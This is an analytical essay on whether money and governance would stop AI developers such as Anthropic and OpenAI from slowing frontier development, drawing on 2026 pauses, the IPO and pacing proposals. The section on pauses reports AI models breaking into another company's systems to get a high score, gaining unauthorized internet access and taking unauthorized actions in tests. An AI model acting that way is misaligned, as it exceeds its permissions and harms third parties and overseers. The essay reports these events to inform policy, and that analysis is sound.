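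In late October, the trust had filled only three of its four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive broke ties on the board. If the six directors had split evenly over a delay, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trust was also entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as giving a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would have given it time to act through its directors.

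The trustees' own views matter too. The four in office when Anthropic went public were a global health leader, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The law professor Kevin Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

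The founders therefore have more influence over the pace than anybody else at Anthropic, and they have money at stake too. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so about $0.8 billion of that loss would fall on the causes they support. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). A founder in that position can disappoint shareholders without suffering much harm. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining.

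### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a charity controls it. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, according to Stokel-Walker. Its safety committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

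The foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth. It owned 26% of the business after the 2025 restructuring, and a stake that size would be worth $325 billion at OpenAI's latest reported valuation. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

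Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, which should make it easier for them to accept a loss. But unlike OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic's trust has no explicit power to stop a release.

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary companies whose founders control them through shares with extra votes. In 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares. These arrangements are common. According to Lichtenberg, 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

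Meta's history shows how much a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore investors. Its shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, partly because shareholders disliked its spending on virtual reality. Mark Zuckerberg cut more than 20,000 jobs over the following months, so the falling price probably had some effect. But the virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and more in each of the next two years. A founder with that much control could slow or speed up AI development against investors' wishes.

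### What happened when OpenAI's board fired Altman?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board's formal position was about as strong as a board's could be. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary, and its directors had no duty to maximize investors' returns. The subsidiary advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

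Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computers, but had no seat on its board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Within days, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them owned a stake in OpenAI and expected to sell some of it in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

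One reading is that the board lost for financial reasons. If the dismissal had wrecked OpenAI, employees and investors would have lost a fortune, and Microsoft had enough money and computers to rebuild the company in-house. The directors could have kept their legal control, but OpenAI might soon have had no staff.

The other reading is that the board failed through its own mistakes. It gave employees little explanation for dismissing Altman and had no lasting replacement for him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it. Many employees admired Altman and might have revolted even without a financial stake in the company. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, although people who took part still dispute what happened.

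Both readings are probably partly right. Employees' loyalty explains why they objected, and Microsoft's money made their threat believable. But the board was trying to remove a chief executive, not to slow development, so the crisis doesn't show that a board would lose if it delayed a model. Employees at another developer might react differently if their directors explained the danger and kept the chief executive. Many employees already say they want a slower pace, as the *Pacing the Frontier* petition showed.

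The crisis does show that a board needs its employees more than its shareholders, because employees can quit immediately and take their knowledge to a competitor, while investors who have already paid for their shares can't take the money back.

### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Some of the largest investors in AI developers also sell them chips or computing. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and roughly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

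An investment like this can fund purchases of the investor's own products. Suppose a chip maker puts $10 billion into a developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back and also holds $10 billion worth of shares, which cost it only $2.5 billion if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the chips, the shares cost the chip maker the full $10 billion.

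Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing to Anthropic, directly or through partners. All seven received Class N shares, which don't let them vote on the board or on general matters.

Suppliers' contracts give them more influence than their shares do. For example, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. AMD bought $2.5 billion of shares at the listing, and the rest still depends on deliveries. Other agreements set out what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic. Still, a developer that stopped expanding could lose money it had been counting on.

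A supplier's financing can encourage growth even if the supplier threatens no one. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of debt for an investment vehicle that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom would want Anthropic to keep earning enough to pay the rent, and Anthropic's further growth would bring Broadcom new orders.

Amazon's interests are more mixed. At the offering price, its stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $200 billion, nearly twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay it by 2036. A disaster that halved Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $100 billion. Amazon therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to grow, but also a strong reason to want it to be careful, at least about dangers that would hurt Anthropic itself.

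### Could investors slow development by withholding money?

Investors have the most influence before they hand over their money. A developer that is losing money needs them to keep investing, and they could refuse because they think it is moving too fast or because they doubt they will ever make a profit.

So far, investors have funded Anthropic rather than restrained it. Its public offering raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The sale succeeded despite volatile technology shares and growing worry about an AI bubble (Ruwitch's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026)). Investors also accepted shares that gave them very little power over the company. Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had identified governance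 as the part of its assessment most likely to change once the details came out.

The private sale and extra shares sold by the banks brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold shares. Of this, $12.5 billion from Google and AMD was not new support, because they had already agreed to provide it later.

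Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Adding the $117 billion gives about $249 billion, before subtracting anything it has spent since. This is three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September. The company could probably keep training new models even if nobody bought another share for several years.

OpenAI is much more exposed. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, Dina reported. At that rate, it would lose about $44 billion a year. The money Anthropic raised in November would cover OpenAI's losses for only about two years and eight months. To break even without more revenue, OpenAI would have to cut its costs by more than half. Research would be an obvious place to start, because cutting the computing power that serves customers would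 also reduce sales.

If investors stopped funding OpenAI alone, OpenAI would slow down, but the industry might not, because OpenAI's researchers and customers could move to Anthropic or Google. A general slowdown would require investors to stop funding nearly all the leading developers, and some of them have other sources of money. Google, for example, could pay for a smaller AI program out of its search profits.

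An investor who worries about safety has little power to slow development. If a pension fund sells its Anthropic shares to a hedge fund, Anthropic still has the cash from the original sale. If the pension fund refuses to buy new shares, another investor will probably buy them at nearly the same price. Its refusal matters only if many others refuse too, and they are more likely to do so for fear of losing money than for fear of AI.

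### Has spending outrun returns?

The case for a collapse begins with the size of the investment. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. If what they bought lasts five years, it has to earn about $140 billion a year to pay for itself. If investors also want a 10% return in the first year, it has to earn another $70 billion that year, for a total of $210 billion before electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate, and they have to pay for their own staff and research out of that.

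Spending in 2027 will add to the total cost. The price of a given level of AI capability keeps falling, and suppliers' investments in their own customers may make demand look stronger than it is. When a customer buys chips with money from the chip maker, the chip maker's rising sales don't prove that anyone outside the industry will pay for the result. A sceptic can accept that AI is useful and still expect most of these investors to lose money.

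The best reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown more than fivefold in a year, from roughly $5 billion a quarter. If it only doubled over the next year, it would pass $210 billion at an annual rate. The comparison is also unfair to the big four, which use many of their new computers for search, advertising and other cloud customers. Amazon expects to be short of computing capacity for at least another year. And Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has shown that a developer can make an adjusted profit while paying to train new models.

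The reply is stronger on present evidence, but it depends on growth that is already slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply sales almost fivefold in a year. At 10% a quarter, sales would rise by less than half in a year, and much of the equipment bought in 2026 would be unlikely to earn back its cost before it wore out.

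An AI crash would probably slow development without stopping it. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they could use, and several went bankrupt in the early 2000s. Internet companies later used that cable cheaply. After an AI crash, surviving developers could likewise rent computers for much less than they had cost to build. Chips become outdated faster than cable, so the cheap capacity wouldn't last as long. A lasting fall in orders would eventually limit how large new models could be.

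Investors also would not choose what a developer cuts. A developer that runs short of cash has to keep the work that brings in money soonest, and safety research that customers don't pay for may be among the first things it cuts. Its owners would also have less to lose from a dangerous release that might save the company. A crash could therefore leave some developers moving more slowly but taking greater risks with each model.

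## What happened when developers slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their development at least twice in 2026. Investors were still funding both companies and no law required the slowdowns, so these decisions are the best evidence so far of what developers do when they are free to choose.

Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describe the summer pauses. Both summer pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI gave the dates of its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and Rojas covers Anthropic's delay in November.

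| Slowdown | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Its models took unauthorized actions during tests | Several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some security tests of unreleased models | Other training, sales |
| OpenAI, August | Its models broke into another company's systems during a test | Two weeks | Some reinforcement learning | Other training, sales |
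| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research, sales |

### Pauses after accidents

In the August case, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in, concluded that the models were trying to get a high score, not following a longer-term plan. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5 model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

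A developer has a business reason to stop after accidents like these. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers during a test might do the same while working for a customer, and few banks or hospitals would buy it. So these pauses are only weak evidence that a developer would pause for the public's sake.

The pauses had no visible effect on sales. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, which included the August pause and all but the last day of the September one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after it announced the August pause. But any sales lost to a training pause would be lost months later. OpenAI released another model in November, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have been ready sooner without the pauses.

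Anthropic gave up product work as well as training time. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, Axios reported. Each team had to meet set security standards before it could return to its previous work. According to Nolan, the transfers began in April, so the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July can't explain all of them.

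New controls may delay the developers more than the pauses did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes and stops the work if they can't resolve the problem in that time. After the September incident, it ended live internet access in frontier training. If such controls slowed research by 2%, OpenAI would lose about a week a year, and within two years it would have lost as much time to them as to the August pause.

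Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan in early September that companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls" and needed to use the extra time to build them. Less than three weeks later, an OpenAI research model gained internet access and the company had to pause again. The second accident may have involved a different weakness, but it suggests two weeks was not enough to make training safe.

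The summer pauses probably hurt the companies less because they came at about the same time. Neither company could use the other's pause to pull far ahead. The companies don't seem to have planned the overlap, since Anthropic disclosed its pause only on September 1, after most of the training had resumed.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic slowed down again in November, this time without an accident beforehand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to give itself time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and said Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

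Anthropic's hold on releases has no fixed end and is separate from this measure, which some news reports treated as a six-week delay in releasing a model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models.

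The hold on releases has already pushed back some launches, so it probably costs Anthropic money sooner than the training delay does. Amodei called the company's delays "costly" but gave no figure.

Anthropic also limited how widely its staff could use one frontier model while testing continued. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable. In the meantime, its researchers can use older models.

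The staff transfers make the lost time harder to recover. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work indefinitely, and in November it began moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It has to pay these people whatever they work on, so the loss is the research they would have done on more capable models. A developer that only postponed a training run could keep the same people working on better methods and make up more of the delay.

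Waiting was unusually easy for Anthropic. It had just raised more money in a public offering than any company before it, and it had new models to sell, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. A delay by a developer with little cash and old models would be better evidence of willingness to sacrifice profit.

Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. The new Democratic majority in the House of Representatives was also promising to regulate AI.

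Amodei argues that caution can help a company compete. Many job candidates have chosen Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a delay can help a developer attract staff and goodwill that offset some of the lost sales. The developer then has a financial reason to be cautious, but only in ways that potential employees and customers can see.

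Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### Was this the delay in the October filing?

Anthropic disclosed in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft of its weights. This was probably the same delay as the November one that Amodei later described, although the public evidence doesn't settle it. The two are similar in length and partly share a purpose, and Anthropic may have decided by October to postpone a training run planned for November.

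But Anthropic described the earlier delay in the past tense, as EconoTimes reported, and a run planned for November was not yet late when Anthropic published the filing on October 26. Amodei also gave better alignment as a purpose, whereas in the filing Anthropic attributed the earlier delay to protecting against theft.

Anthropic may have postponed pretraining twice within a few months, by more than ten weeks in total if both delays affected the same model. If there was only one delay, investors had known about most of it for five weeks before Amodei announced it.

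### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. They closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. This doesn't prove that investors reward caution, because many other AI companies' shares rose that day too. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 rose 0.6% and the Nasdaq index, which contains more technology companies, rose 1.4%. Seagate and Western Digital, two data storage makers that had not delayed any models, each gained more than 10%.

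AI shares were recovering from a steep fall when Amodei announced the delay on Monday, November 30. Anthropic's shares had dropped more than 10% on their second day of trading (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, below the offering price of $83 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). They rose 11% on Friday, November 27 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

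To measure the effect of an announcement, economists estimate how much a share price would have moved without it and subtract that from the actual change. Suppose Anthropic's shares normally move twice as far as the Nasdaq. The index rose 1.45% on Monday, so the shares should have risen about 3%, which leaves 13 percentage points unexplained. The same method leaves more than 6 points unexplained on Friday, when the index rose 2.3% and Anthropic announced no delay. Economists would normally use months of past prices to judge whether a 13-point gap was unusual, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days.

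Two-thirds of Monday's gain also came after the first trade. The shares had closed at about $91.88 on Friday, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026) reports that they opened at $96.63 on Monday. Investors usually react to public news within minutes, so something else may have caused much of the later rise.

One candidate is cryptography. According to a New York Post report cited by AiSeek, rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat some kinds of encryption, and investors expected an announcement. Such a discovery would suggest that the company's unreleased models were extremely capable.

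The delay could have had the same effect. If Anthropic holds back models because they need stronger safeguards, investors may conclude that the models are powerful and will sell well later. The share price would then rise because investors expect more capable models, and they might have been even happier with an immediate release.

The gain was also much larger than six weeks could plausibly be worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion before the announcement, so a 7% rise added more than $100 billion. A delay that only postpones sales puts a few billion dollars of profit at stake. If extra safety explained the whole rise, investors would have to believe that six weeks of work had lowered the chance of ruin by about seven percentage points.

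Later trading doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's shares closed at $111.78 on December 2 and passed $123 during trading the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). By then, US agencies had confirmed that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and shares in several security companies were also rising sharply.

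The price shows that a developer can announce a six-week delay without its shares collapsing. The delay may still have lowered the price by a few percent while other news raised it by more.

### How much did the delay slow AI down?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied Gan's baseline. The group models how AI speeds up AI research to project when milestones arrive with and without a given policy. The results vary widely because many inputs are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

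The effect is only two or three days out of six weeks because Anthropic did not stop its research. If its researchers worked at 94% of their normal speed for 42 days, they would fall about two and a half days behind. They could then use what they had learned to make the postponed model better than it would have been in November.

Amodei expects continued research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay to Anthropic's next model. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of when AI would become dangerous, which may take several more generations of models. The next Claude could reach customers a month late even if a much more powerful model in 2028 arrived only a few days late. Anthropic would then lose about a month of sales from its new model while barely changing the pace of AI.

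The estimate of two or three days also leaves out the main purpose of the delay, because it measures only how much the delay slowed progress. Anthropic wanted to spend the six weeks making one model safer, and that work could be valuable even if later models arrived on schedule.

The 14-day wait could slow progress more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept up the wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

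Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster. If they wait 14 days before using it, they lose the equivalent of 2.3 days of work at the new speed. If the model would double their speed, they lose seven days, and four such waits lose them 28. The wait therefore delays research more as AI does more of the work, which is also when slowing down might matter most. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, so it could drop the wait just as it began to have a large effect.

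### What Anthropic did when OpenAI was gaining

Just after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic considered a launch before its listing to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was gaining quickly at the time. The Straits Times reported that Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, a company that manages corporate expenses, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, spending on OpenAI's models had passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

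Some potential investors were asking whether OpenAI would take Anthropic's customers, while others thought large companies would be slow to switch. Anthropic was also weighing the cost of new models against investors' wish for earlier profits. Investor pressure therefore gave Anthropic reasons for and against a launch, which could protect its sales but would also cost money. One of the people who described the discussions said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety before deciding.

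Anthropic released a model that month, Claude Opus 5.5, and three more before its listing. Some of them may have been planned long before Astra appeared, so the releases don't prove that Anthropic hurried. But it announced the November delay only after those launches and the listing. That timing fits a company that is more willing to slow down when it can afford to than when a competitor is winning customers. If the delay disclosed in October was separate, though, Anthropic had also postponed pretraining before its listing, when it had less money.

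Anthropic's written policy also makes its restraint depend on competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models, includes the promise to delay that it weakened in February 2026. The promise no longer applies if Anthropic believes it lacks a significant lead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

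That argument may be right, but the revised policy requires the least of Anthropic when competition is closest, which is when a delay would cost the company most. In November Anthropic chose a delay that the policy did not require, despite strong competition from OpenAI. But it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and Johnson took Amodei to be suggesting that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it.

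### Why a longer delay would be harder

Both companies kept selling their existing models throughout, and their revenue was growing fast enough to hide a small loss of sales. OpenAI's pauses ended within two weeks. Anthropic's longer delay had barely begun by early December, so its effect on sales was still unknown. These cases therefore don't show what a developer would do if it kept losing customers for months.

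Anthropic's sales suggest this might start when its newest model is about six months old, because most of its revenue comes from models younger than that. If its next model takes five months from the start of pretraining to release, starting in mid-November would have put it on sale in mid-April, when Fable 5.2 was five months old. Starting at the beginning of January would put it on sale in early June, when Fable 5.2 would be almost seven months old. With another three months of delay, Fable 5.2 would be almost ten months old when the next model went on sale.

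Customers wouldn't all leave when a model turned six months old, and Anthropic could improve its existing models in the meantime. But a competitor would have more time to release something clearly better. If it did, Anthropic would lose part of the income it needs for its computing contracts.

A long delay would be even harder for OpenAI, because it needs investors to keep covering its losses. An 11-day pause hardly affects their willingness to do so, but a six-month pause could force OpenAI to ask for more money while its models were falling behind.

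In January, Anthropic may face the first real test of whether a developer will put caution ahead of sales. It has said it may extend the delay if it is still dissatisfied with its safety work. Doing so while OpenAI sold a clearly better model would be much stronger evidence of such caution than anything either company did in 2026.

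## Could developers slow down together, and would the money stop them?

A developer that alone delays a model by six weeks gets its sales later and risks losing customers to a rival that didn't wait. Permanently losing even a small share of its customers can cost it far more than the delay in sales. If every developer waited the same six weeks, no rival would have a newer model to offer those customers, so an agreement could remove most of the cost of waiting.

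### The employees' petition

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers published the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The Decoder pointed out that they did not ask for a pause.

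The signatories' reason is that AI may soon automate AI research, after which models could improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. Industry and governments might then need "the option to buy time". The signatories argue that no company or country can slow down alone, because each is under pressure to keep up with the rest.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, says that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Axios reported that OpenAI helped with the wording. So the employees were not rebelling against their employers. But the endorsements are weak evidence that either company would accept a limit, because a company that supports creating a way to slow or stop development gives up little until someone has to use it.

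### What Amodei proposes

In September, Amodei set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check what the other was doing.

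Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also expects that developers could do this work without giving up any commercial advantage if they slowed down together.

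In November he proposed five principles for a federal law. Lifland quotes most of the details.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee |
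| A speed limit on self-improvement | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Developers advance no faster than their safety measures can keep up |

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and a developer that followed the rules could still be liable for harm it caused by carelessness.

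Lifland estimates that the waiting period, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days on its own, while Amodei recommends that everybody wait four to six times as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competition. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step that Anthropic may extend. The leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", he writes in a passage quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A 90-day wait could therefore use up most of a developer's lead if its rivals did not wait too.

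### Would an agreement be legal?

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company doesn't break this law by deciding alone to delay a model. But if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, a court may treat the agreement much like a deal to produce less and keep prices high.

Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety. Governments would have to allow the talks but not take part in them, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

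On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs want triple damages, so if a jury decided that slower progress had cost customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion.

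The plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. Two executives who publicly favor a slower pace may not have promised each other anything. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep any talks vague, and a vague agreement is hard to enforce.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether such agreements needed special protection. Most of the experts quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several wanted the antitrust agencies to say in advance what they would allow. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

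The experts' suspicion is reasonable, because developers could make money from a slowdown. If four of them each agreed to cut research spending by $5 billion a year, together they would save $20 billion a year, and they might lose very few sales if their customers had no better alternative. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

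An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin reports that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

This obstacle is legal, not commercial. It mostly affects private agreements, which developers would not need if Congress required them all to wait 60 days.

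### Cheating and staying out

Developers would also need to know that their rivals were keeping to the agreement. A very large training run is hard to hide completely because it needs a data center and a lot of electricity. But a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and on a company's private computers, so a developer could secretly keep improving its methods during a slowdown.

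Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this. Anthropic offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that they can stay independent. If the evaluators earn much less than the engineers beside them, he argues, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in AI. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it.

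Karpf's objection is a good reason to give evaluators public funding and legal powers, but it doesn't show that voluntary evaluators are useless, since even a badly paid one might notice a secret training run. Checking on developers is hard partly for technical reasons and partly because they keep their methods secret to stop competitors from copying them.

A developer that never joins a slowdown is a purely commercial problem for those that do. Suppose four equal developers each make $10 billion in new sales a quarter, and any developer that waits loses a fifth of those sales to the ones that don't. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion, and the other three gain about $0.7 billion each. If three wait, the fourth gains $6 billion. The reward for staying out grows as more developers join, so the last one is the hardest to persuade.

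Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, both publicly supported Amodei's September essay. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to anything.

### Chinese developers

If all American developers agreed to slow down, they could still lose their lead to China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they, not authoritarian governments, set its rules. It attributes democracies' large advantage in computing power to American and allied innovation and to US limits on chip exports.

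The more American developers slow down, the less time this lead gives them. Suppose the lead is seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. If American developers halted and Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese would catch up in seven months. If the Americans worked at half speed, it would take 14 months, and at 80% of full speed, almost three years. Catching up might take longer, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy.

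Amodei wants to use some of the lead for safety and protect the rest. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to limit China's access to advanced chips. Amodei also welcomed an agreement between the United States and China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Lifland thinks developers need many years, not one or two, to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

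The fear that a dictatorship will get powerful AI first would remain even if charities ran all the American developers. But those developers also fear losing customers to cheap Chinese models, and a limit on American companies alone would increase that risk. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when a company that talks about national security is mostly worried about its sales.

### Why small groups organize better

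If private agreements are illegal or unstable, developers need a government to impose the same limit on everyone. Whether a government does depends partly on who lobbies it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often beats a much larger group whose members each have little at stake.

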